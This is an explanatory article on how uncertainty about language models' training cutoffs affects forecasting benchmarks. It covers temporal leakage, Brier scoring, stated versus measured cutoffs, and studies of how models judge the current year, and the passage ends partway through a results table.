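# How language models' uncertainty about their own training cutoff distorts tests on future events

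## Why models are tested on events after their training cutoff

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and conversation. The training cutoff is the date when that collection ends. Anything the model knows without looking it up comes from text written before then. A model whose data end in the summer of 2025 may describe the 2024 US presidential election in detail, but it can only guess about the winter after its cutoff.

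Forecasting means putting probabilities on events that haven't happened yet, and several research groups have claimed that language models now do it about as well as people. Researchers test such claims with questions about events after a model's training cutoff, because the model can't answer them from memory. Suppose that the town of Eastmere (an invented place) approved a tram line in a referendum on 7 December 2025. The question is "Will Eastmere's voters approve the tram line on 7 December 2025?" A model trained on news reports of the result can answer from memory, but one whose training data end in summer 2025 has to work from what the line would cost, how Eastmere voted before, and how often towns approve such projects. If the second model's probabilities prove accurate over many questions of this kind, memory of the results is a poor explanation.

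### Waiting for the answer, or already having it

The cleanest way to run the test is to ask the model about Eastmere in November 2025, write down its probability, and wait for the result. Nobody knows the result in November, so nobody can cheat. Tests of human forecasters typically work this way. The drawback, as Levy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, is that a question about a US presidential election can take years to resolve (forecasters' term for the answer becoming known). Models go out of date sooner than that. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the company released that model on 17 February 2026 and already classes it as legacy. If a test had to wait a year for its answers, most users would have stopped using the model by the time the results came in.

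The alternative is a backtest, an evaluation on questions whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. The evaluator picks a past date T, restricts the forecaster to what it could have known at T, and asks about events between T and the present. This is nearly impossible with people, who can't unlearn the news, but a language model's training cutoff seems to impose the restriction automatically. Levy sets out the reasoning: developers typically announce when they collected the data, and a model can't have learned of later events through that data, so questions that resolved afterwards can serve as a test with known answers. The evaluator can ask about Eastmere and a thousand other events and score the answers immediately.

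Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, see the appeal but still call the live test the gold standard. They worry about temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster by any route (in finance this is called lookahead bias). Search tools are the obvious route. When they limited a web search for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, to January–September 2024, the results included a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Search results can leak information even when the page dates are correct. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 put US politics near the top, although the date had no such strong association until 2021, probably because today's search engine ranks old pages using current information. To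 get around the problem, Levy let models read Wikipedia articles only in versions no later than the simulated date.

The questions themselves can also leak answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator reuses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer is no. A model could work that out without any record of her death if it knew the year and that it was taking a backtest. Paleka and colleagues examined a published set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 and found that at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

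The Eastmere question doesn't have that flaw, because the vote had a fixed date and could have gone either way. If the model also has no search tool, it can only know the result from memory. The backtest then depends entirely on the evaluator having the right cutoff date.

### Scoring a probability

A single answer of 0.8 to the Eastmere question is neither right nor wrong, so evaluators need a measure that works on probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

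Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A model that gave the tram line a probability of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 once the voters approve it. Had they rejected it, the score would have been 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. If that probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20.

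A Brier score means little unless you know which questions it came from. A forecaster who knows only that a kind of event happens a fraction b of the time, and always answers b, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Nearly every forecaster will therefore get a low score on a set with many improbable events, and Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing scores across questions with different base rates.

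Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives a probability of about 0.7 on ten questions, including the Eastmere one, and seven of the events happen, it is well calibrated at that level. If only four happen, it is overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question for each on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% where the forecaster said 10%, so the more useful forecast has the worse calibration. It has the better (lower) Brier score, however, at roughly 0.0085 compared with 0.0099,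 which is a good reason to report both measures.

### Which date is the cutoff?

So far "the cutoff" has been one date. Developers train a model in two phases, and each phase has data of its own. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across the bulk of the collection. In post-training the developer turns the result into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the better ones. NVIDIA, the chip maker, gives an end date for each phase of its open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: September 2025 for the pre-training data and May 2026 for the post-training data. The Eastmere vote falls between them. Much of the later material is synthetic mathematics, code and tool use, so a local referendum probably isn't in it, but the September date can't rule that out.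 (NVIDIA also puts the period of training-data collection at 2013 to December 2025, which fits neither date.)

The stated cutoff is whatever date the developer publishes as the end of a model's knowledge or training data, and those are two different things. In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* defined both. The "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of data used, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first was July 2025 and the second January 2025, half a year earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* also give the two dates separately, while Google's *Gemini models* has a single "knowledge cutoff" for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The same vote lands in a different place for each model:

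| Model | Dates the developer states | Release | The Eastmere vote, 7 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Knowledge: January 2025 | Latest update November 2025 | After the latest update |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reliable knowledge: May 2025; training data: August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | After both stated dates, before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reliable knowledge: August 2025; training data: January 2026 | 17 February 2026 | Between the two stated dates |
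| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Pre-training: September 2025; post-training: May 2026 | 11 August 2026 | Between the two stated dates |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reliable knowledge and training data: both May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Before both stated dates |

An evaluator who takes August 2025 as Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff would accept the Eastmere question as a fair test, but it may not be one, given Anthropic's training-data date for the model. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* describes Sonnet 4.6 as "trained on data up until August 2025". That is the model's reliable-knowledge date, whereas the dates listed there for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are their training-data dates.

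Developers give less detail about the cutoffs of their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in the lineup and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two separate dates. The Hub (Anthropic, 2026) explains the May 2026 cutoff of Claude Opus 5 but gives no cutoff for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Paleka and colleagues observe that developers publish these dates to warn users about stale answers, not as a guarantee for people who build forecasting tests. A date may, for example, cover only pre-training and leave out user-preference data that the developer collected later.

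The release date is safer. Nearly all providers leave a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which store what it learned) unchanged after release, so the weights can't contain anything later. Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound, except that developers can still add facts through the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, when the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Using the release date also discards every question from the months before it, which means losing about ten months of events for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, if November 2025 counts as its release, and about two for Claude Opus 5. Of the models in the table, only Gemini passes this stricter rule on the Eastmere question.

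Two other dates come from the model's behaviour. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's measured knowledge of a given kind of fact declines. It can differ between subjects, so it might be later for football results than for municipal referendums. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023, which matches the company's documentation. Such a match is weak evidence about the weights, since a developer can train a model to repeat the official date, and the three dates often differ when measured.

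Training also can't supply today's date. People use a model for months or years after its release, and its weights don't change during that time. If an evaluator asks about the Eastmere vote a year after the count and the prompt doesn't include the date, a model with training data up to August 2025 may well treat the present as autumn 2025 and the vote as still to come.

### Four ways to arrive at 0.92

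Two facts about the Eastmere question decide what a model's answer to it is worth. One is whether the outcome was in the training data. The other is whether the model takes the vote to be past or future. They can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | The model takes the vote to be past | The model takes the vote to be in the future |
|---|---|---|
| **The outcome was in the training data** | **Open recall.** The model reports that the voters approved the line, and they did. | **Hidden recall.** The model calls approval likely and presents this as a forecast, but the number comes from a remembered result. |
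| **The outcome was not in the training data** | **False recall.** The model reports a result as a fact, with no record of one behind it. | **Genuine forecast.** The model estimates the chance from what it knew before the vote. |

Hidden recall is hidden from the evaluator, and the term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. A model may be unable to tell when it learned something, and a half-remembered headline could raise its estimate while its explanation discusses polls and costs. False recall also includes a case outside its cell, in which a model did read the result but reports it wrongly. A false recall can be correct by luck, as when a model makes up an approval in Eastmere that happens to match the count.

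A model that doesn't know an event's outcome still bases its forecast on what it learned in training, which may include other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023. A model trained on those pages can repeat the crowd's estimate without knowing the result or doing much reasoning of its own.

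Suppose the evaluator asks only for a probability and the model answers 0.92. All four cases can produce that answer. Because the voters approved the line, the Brier score is (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064 in each case, so a remembered result scores the same as a skilled forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't distinguish the cases either. A long run of confident correct answers could come from forecasting skill or from news in the training data, and a run of confident wrong answers could come from false recall or overconfidence.

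To tell them apart, the evaluator needs evidence about the table's rows and columns besides the score. For a few models, the row can be checked directly, at least in principle. NVIDIA says that it releases its final pre-training and post-training data alongside Nemotron, some of it only on approval, so an evaluator could search that data for reports of the Eastmere count. Anthropic describes the training data of its current models as a proprietary mix, so an outsider has only the published dates and what can be measured from the model's answers. The column is harder to check. The evaluator can ask the model whether it thinks the vote is over, but the reply is another output of the same model, so it isn't independent evidence.

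## The real end of a model's knowledge and the model's own estimate of it

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data for the Eastmere result can check which dated texts the model predicts best, or quiz it on dated events and see when its correct answers stop. The evaluator can also ask the model for its cutoff, but the date it gives often has little to do with what it knows.

### Which version of a page the model predicts best

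The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They define it as the date of the version of a resource that matches a model most closely, where a resource is something like Wikipedia or the archive of the *New York Times*. To find that version they use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th:

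perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each actual token in a passage a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 on that passage. If the model had seen the passage many times in training, the probabilities would be higher and the perplexity lower.

Suppose the November 2025 version of Eastmere's Wikipedia article mentions a coming referendum, and the January 2026 version gives the result. A model that learned from the November version will usually predict the text of that version better. With a single article the difference could be noise, so Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting the same pages, whereas a news archive grows by adding new ones, and a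 model could be up to date on one source and behind on the other.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on the opening of every document, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. One model's perplexity isn't comparable with another's, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month at 0, where perplexity is lowest, is the effective cutoff. The curve often has a broad bottom, so they advise reading the result as a range of dates. Smaller models gave bumpier curves with the same low point, and the method worked with as few as 100 documents a month.

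Measuring perplexity on dated text locates the cutoff well for models with simple training data. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity on Wikipedia is lowest for versions from about that month. Their perplexity on news starts to rise with articles from early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl ends. Newer models match their official dates much less closely. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicts the version from mid-2019, almost four years older.

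These models' training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could investigate the mismatch. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens, searched them for text resembling their Wikipedia articles, and matched each result to the closest monthly version. They traced the mismatch to two causes.

One cause is that the software developers use to remove repeated text before training misses much of it. C4, a widely used web collection, still contained a pair of documents that differed only in their spacing, and RedPajama's data contained exact copies. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other websites got in, so a model trained on FalconRW still has an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

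The other cause is old text in new web crawls. Most developers use Common Crawl, an archive that periodically collects a large sample of the web. A crawl from 2023 contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016, because other sites copied the articles years ago and never updated the copies. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents are versions from before 2023, and their number peaks around the date at which the model's perplexity is lowest.

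The Pile avoided this problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, enough to outweigh the outdated ones. When Cheng and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without those extra copies, the sharp low point disappeared and the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia moved earlier.

Checks of this kind depend on open data. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also applied the method to some closed models but couldn't verify what it found. (Ai2 is the research institute that develops the open Olmo models, one of which was in the study.)

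The date of the best-matching Wikipedia version is a risky cutoff to use in a forecasting test. RedPajama's data included the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so the model may well have learned from it who won an election in 2021. An evaluator who took mid-2019 as the cutoff and asked about that election would be testing memory. The evaluator needs the date after which the model's knowledge declines. News articles give a closer estimate of that date, since the model's perplexity on them rises once the crawls stop. However, Cheng and colleagues couldn't extend the news test beyond July 2020 because Common Crawl had removed *New York Times* articles from its recent collections over copyright.

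### Where the right answers stop

Measuring perplexity also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out most closed models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models questions instead, so they could test 35 models, both open and closed. They started from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 after checking each by hand. A question qualified if nobody could reliably have answered it before the news came out. They could therefore ask for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, but not the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which was known in advance.

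That leaves about seven questions for each week. The prompt instructs the model to answer concisely, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second language model marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its marks agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

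To find the drop, Pęzik and colleagues put the marks in order of date and run a change-point algorithm called PELT. It looks for the dates that best divide the series into stretches with different averages. For shifts in an average, the usual form of the calculation picks the breaks that minimise

Σ (score − average of its stretch)² + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding a break for every wobble. Take eight invented weekly averages: 1.7, 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2. Treated as one stretch, they have an average of 0.95 and squared differences that add up to 4.54. A break after the fourth week brings that down to 0.04, so the algorithm keeps the break unless β is larger than 4.5. Nobody has to tell it how many breaks to expect, so it can find several in one model.

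xAI's Grok-4 shows about what one would hope for. It averages 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024, the month that xAI states as its cutoff. The scores then fall in two steps a few weeks apart, while refusals go from 6.5% of questions to 77%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also has two breaks, but they are nearly two years apart. It averages 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues call such dates partial cutoffs. They suggest that the model's initial pre-training may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added a thinner layer of news up to the end of 2024.

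The dates of the breaks cast some doubt on this reading. Twelve of the 35 models have their first break between 12 and 26 February 2023. They come from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which are unlikely to have all finished a training phase in the same fortnight. The news items drawn from March 2023 onwards may instead have been more obscure, which would lower the scores of models with a patchy memory whatever their training schedule. Grok-4 has no break at that point, but it answers nearly everything from those years, so slightly harder questions might not affect it. Either way, a partial cutoff is better evidence about a model's training when other models don't share it.

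A model's size also affects its measured cutoff. Google states the same cutoff, August 2024, for the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the larger model has its last break in May 2024 and the smaller one in January 2024. The smaller model scores only 0.36 even before its break. If both models learned from the same news, the smaller one retained less of it, and its measured cutoff came out four months earlier.

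| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
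| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

All the dates in the table are those that Pęzik and colleagues give. (For Grok-4's self-reported cutoff they give one month in their text and another in their results.)

The refusal column affects what a detected drop means, because a model that answers "I don't know" gets no credit, whether it lacks the fact or has learned in post-training to decline anything after a certain date. GPT-4o's scores drop sharply at the end of October 2023, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues report that GPT-4o denies knowledge of all events from November 2023 onwards, and they warn that a model's real knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. With refusals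 at 99%, the benchmark can't show whether GPT-4o knows about any of those later events. Models can also refuse questions about events from before their stated cutoff, as the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 did unusually often in *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of questions about notable world events. One remedy is to make models answer and to record separately whether they claim to know, as *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) does.

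Pęzik and colleagues describe their result as the earliest probable cutoff, which is useful for someone who wants to know when a chatbot's answers might be out of date. A forecasting test needs the opposite bound, the latest date from which the model could have learned anything. For gpt-oss-120b, the detected cutoff is September 2023, but OpenAI's stated cutoff is the following summer. An evaluator who used the detected date could test the model on ten months of events that were in its training data.

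gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also has the strangest combination in the table. Asked for its cutoff, it says September 2021. Asked about events after September 2023, it refuses only 32% of the time, despite the instruction not to speculate. Its average score on all those questions is 0.19 out of 2, so even if every point came from the questions it attempted, those averaged no more than 0.28. Most of its answers about later events must therefore be wrong. In other words, the model gives a cutoff two years before its measured one and produces false recalls about events after both. Its cautious date is no protection against invention.

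How often a model does this seems to depend more on post-training than on knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a PLLuM model that other developers made from it by further pre-training. Mistral Small attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong. The PLLuM model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after its cutoff (7.9%), which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to guesses and marking errors. The automatic evaluator can give a high mark to an answer such as "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025", although the boxer died that March. A few correct answers about a period are therefore poor evidence that the training data covered it.

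### How a model comes to hold a date for itself

Models' self-reported cutoffs don't closely follow the dates at which their knowledge is found to drop. Of the 34 models in which Pęzik and colleagues detected any drop, at least 20 gave a date earlier than their last drop and nine gave a later one. If models inferred their cutoffs from where their knowledge thins out, the self-reported dates should roughly follow the detected ones.

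Some of the cutoffs that models state look copied. The four Meta models tested each gave exactly the cutoff that Meta publishes, although their measured knowledge fell away three to nine months earlier. A developer can cause this by fine-tuning a model on examples in which the assistant states its cutoff, or by putting the date in the system prompt. The two gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 give September 2021, the stated cutoff of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes does too. These models probably learned the date from chat transcripts in which an older assistant gave it as its own cutoff, though Pęzik and colleagues didn't test this.

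*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on where a model's sense of time comes from. The paper studies the year a model treats as the present, which isn't quite the same as its cutoff, although the tested models put the present close to the end of their data.

They measure it in two ways. The associative year comes from grammar. They give the model the opening "In 1960 there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. A model trained on recent text favours "was" or "were". For "In 2040 there" it favours "is", "are" or "will". The associative year is the earliest year y at which the past tense loses:

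P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will), after "In y there"

These five words account for more than 90% of the model's probability on average, so the comparison leaves out little. It counts present and future tense together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The prompt doesn't include a question about the date, so the result reflects how people write about each year in the model's training data.

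The declarative year is the year a model outputs when a prompt requires it to name the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues calculate it by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year.

They measured the associative year in 13 base models, which are pre-trained models with no post-training. On average, it was 0.85 years (about ten months) from the end of the pre-training data, while the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The perplexity method was off by only six months for the five models trained on the Pile, but by three to more than five years for the other eight, which learned from newer and larger web crawls. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which was designed to find the version of Wikipedia a model matches best rather than the last day of the data.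 Still, verb tense is clearly the better guide for an evaluator who wants the last day.

Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") lowers the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but produces one large outlier. OLMo2-7B, an open model from Ai2, has data ending in December 2023 but switches tense at January 2029, 61 months too late. With only the year in the prompt, it was off by one year. It accounts for over half of the total error on the month version, and the other 12 models have an average error of a little under five months. An evaluator testing a single model can't tell in advance whether its error will be as large as OLMo2-7B's.

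Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried other sentence openings and sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019" and "The party is fun in 2019". The models' predictions changed near the cutoff in these cases too.

Knowledge of events was a much worse guide to a model's cutoff. OLMo2 models were asked about 18 things that change over time, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the remaining 15% they made something up. After fine-tuning, the models refused 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

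Van Adrichem and colleagues used OLMo2's public training data to trace where the associative year comes from. Ai2 pre-trained these models in two stages, first on a broad web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. The researchers counted how often each year appears with each tense in the two collections and worked out the year that the counts alone imply. Between the stages, the year implied by counts of the exact phrase moved from 2020 to 2024. The associative year of the 1-billion-parameter model moved from 2021 to 2023, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 2022 to 2024. It hardly changed within each stage and persisted through post-training. The associative year seems to come from a statistical regularity in the training text.

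The declarative year instead comes from supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. During pre-training, the OLMo2 models gave scattered answers. Near the end of it, the smaller model's average was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 whenever they gave a year, with about ten times the confidence. That was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

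Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data to find out whether it was copying the year from those examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave the same year for all the prompts, but that year was now 2021. When they shifted the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the declarative year shifted with them. Moving the examples 200 years forward, for instance, produced the answer 2223. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to answer the question consistently, and the dates in the examples largely determine the answer.

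The two years also work differently inside the model. For the associative year, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's internal activity, just after it reads the year, that controls the tense. Replacing the value for 1960 with the value for 2040 switches the model from "was" to the present or future. They found nothing comparable for the declarative year. The parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

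Stating the current year in a prompt can change the year a model names while rarely bringing its associative year into line. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt for 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned on such prompts named the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its associative year matched in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

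The problem persists in newer models. Three of the Qwen 3.5 models named the requested year every time. In two of them, the associative year matched for about 1% of the years or fewer, and in the largest, with 27 billion parameters, it matched for 53.3%. No other tested model reached 40%. The 53.3% result hints that a stated date can influence some models' language more than others', but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the match rate for Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter version was only 25.6%.

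The year-shifted fine-tuning brought the associative year within three years of targets of 2017, 2029 and 2041, but it failed completely for 2223. Direct edits to the model's weights could move either year, though an edit that moved one barely changed the other.

So a model can answer "2015" when an evaluator asks for the year and still write about 2018 in the past tense. The study did not test forecasts, so we don't know from it whether this associative year also affects a model's probabilities. It does show that a model agreeing the year is 2015 is weak evidence that the rest of its behaviour has changed. It also explains how self-reported cutoffs could be so wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year, not their cutoff, but if fine-tuning examples determine the year a model gives, they can presumably determine the cutoff it gives too.

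### Does thin recent text make models guess too early?

Many of the dates in this section are too early, possibly for a reason unrelated to fine-tuning. People go on writing about a month for years after it ends, in reviews, court rulings, anniversary pieces, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. When a developer collects training data, most of the text that will ever exist about the latest months hasn't been written yet. A model that judges its cutoff by how much it has read about each period would therefore estimate too early a date.

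Suppose that people write 100 documents about each month while it is happening and 10 more in each of the following 36 months, for a total of 460. Suppose also that the training data end on 31 December 2025.

| Month | Months of later writing in the data | Documents about it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 36 | 460 |
| November 2024 | 13 | 230 |
| June 2025 | 6 | 160 |
| December 2025 | 0 | 100 |

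If the model counts a month as known when it has seen at least half of the usual 460 documents, it will place its cutoff in November 2024, thirteen months too early. The Eastmere vote took place on 7 December 2025, so reports of the result are in the data, yet the model treats the vote as more than a year away, which makes hidden recall possible. The error depends heavily on the threshold. A model that needs only a quarter of the usual amount would place its cutoff in October 2025, two months too early.

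The same figures produce a lag in the tense test. If people write about a month in the present tense while it lasts and in the past tense later, the past tense overtakes the present only after more than ten months of later writing. The verb after "In [month] there" would therefore switch tense at March 2025, nine months before the data end.

The idea has no obvious author and no known direct test, but there is some indirect evidence for it. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models with 20,000 questions whose answers change from year to year, and found that LLaMA 2, with data into 2022, mostly gave answers that were right in about 2019. Fine-tuning could get models to use more recent knowledge, even when the questions didn't mention a date. So the models had learned the recent facts but favored older ones, as they would if recent text were scarce. The outdated Nobel laureates and Olympic hosts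 in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests also fit this explanation, as does their count of years in OLMo2's pre-training data. The most frequent year was 2008 in one stage and 2010 in the other, although the data run to 2023. A gap of 13 years or more is far longer than the example would predict, so something besides slow accumulation must contribute, perhaps the outdated copies that Cheng and colleagues found.

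The tense results are less clear. The associative year is earlier than the real cutoff year for eight of the 13 base models, the same for four and later for one. This leans toward what accumulation would predict, but the 13 models aren't independent. Five were trained on the Pile, and three are Llama models with the same cutoff and the same error. In the month version, five models have an associative date after their real cutoff, which accumulation alone shouldn't produce.

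Even if the hypothesis is right about base models, it probably explains little about the cutoffs that finished assistants report. Fine-tuning overwrites the base model's estimate, as OLMo2's jump from 2011 to 2023 shows. A shortage of recent text can't easily explain gpt-oss-120b's answer of September 2021, since the model's measured knowledge holds up for another two years. The Meta models have the opposite error and give dates later than their last measured drop. Developers can also offset the shortage by repeating recent text, much as the Pile repeats Wikipedia.

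A proper test would pre-train two copies of the same model on text up to the same final date, one on the text as collected and the other on text with equal amounts about every month. If models place their cutoff too early because recent text is scarce, the second copy should place its cutoff later than the first, and closer to the truth, before any fine-tuning has taught it a date.

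## Whether a model can tell which outcomes it already knows

An evaluator who distrusts a model's self-reported cutoff could instead ask it about each event, for example "Do you already know how Eastmere voted?" If the replies were reliable, the evaluator could drop every event for which the model answered yes and use the rest as a forecasting test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, a paper by Lingfei Qian and colleagues dated 30 October 2026, tests this approach with the FinDendro benchmark. The approach fails for the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, which correctly answers 61% of the questions about facts it labels as unknown. Random guessing would give about 27%.

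### Four prompts for every fact

FinDendro has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly values of twelve economic series, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price. Another 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate in a given month. Just over half the facts date from 2021 or later, because current models' cutoffs fall in that period. Qian and colleagues use each economic figure as first published and reverse later stock splits to recover the share price traders saw on the day.

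Each fact appears in four prompts, which the model receives in separate conversations. For US inflation in June 2023, where the candidate answers are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, they look like this:

| Prompt | What it asks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What inflation was in June 2023 | The four values |
| Recall | To recall the figure from memory, and to say so if the model doesn't know it | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
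| Prediction | To predict inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | The same, after an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 | The same as for the prediction prompt |

The model replies with a single letter. In the last three prompts, that letter indicates both a value and whether the model claims to know it. "Claiming to know" refers only to this choice of letter.

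A model could do well on such questions without remembering anything. Economic figures often barely move from one month to the next, so the candidate closest to last month's value is correct for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues leave those out when they measure knowledge, which leaves 1,007. The Federal Reserve is even more predictable, since it left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months. For these facts they use balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months, so a model that always answers "unchanged" gets one third. The 1,007 numerical facts have four options each and the 333 policy facts have three, so the accuracy of random guessing on these 1,340 controlled facts is

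(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The answers also yield two dates for each model. If B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is chance, the threshold for knowledge is halfway between them:

threshold = C + ½ × (B − C)

The effective cutoff for these facts is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the share of facts the model claims to know stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

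### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

In the table below, accuracy was measured with the value prompt and claims with the recall prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the two Qwen models are much smaller models from Alibaba.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't | Effective cutoff | Claim boundary |
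|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
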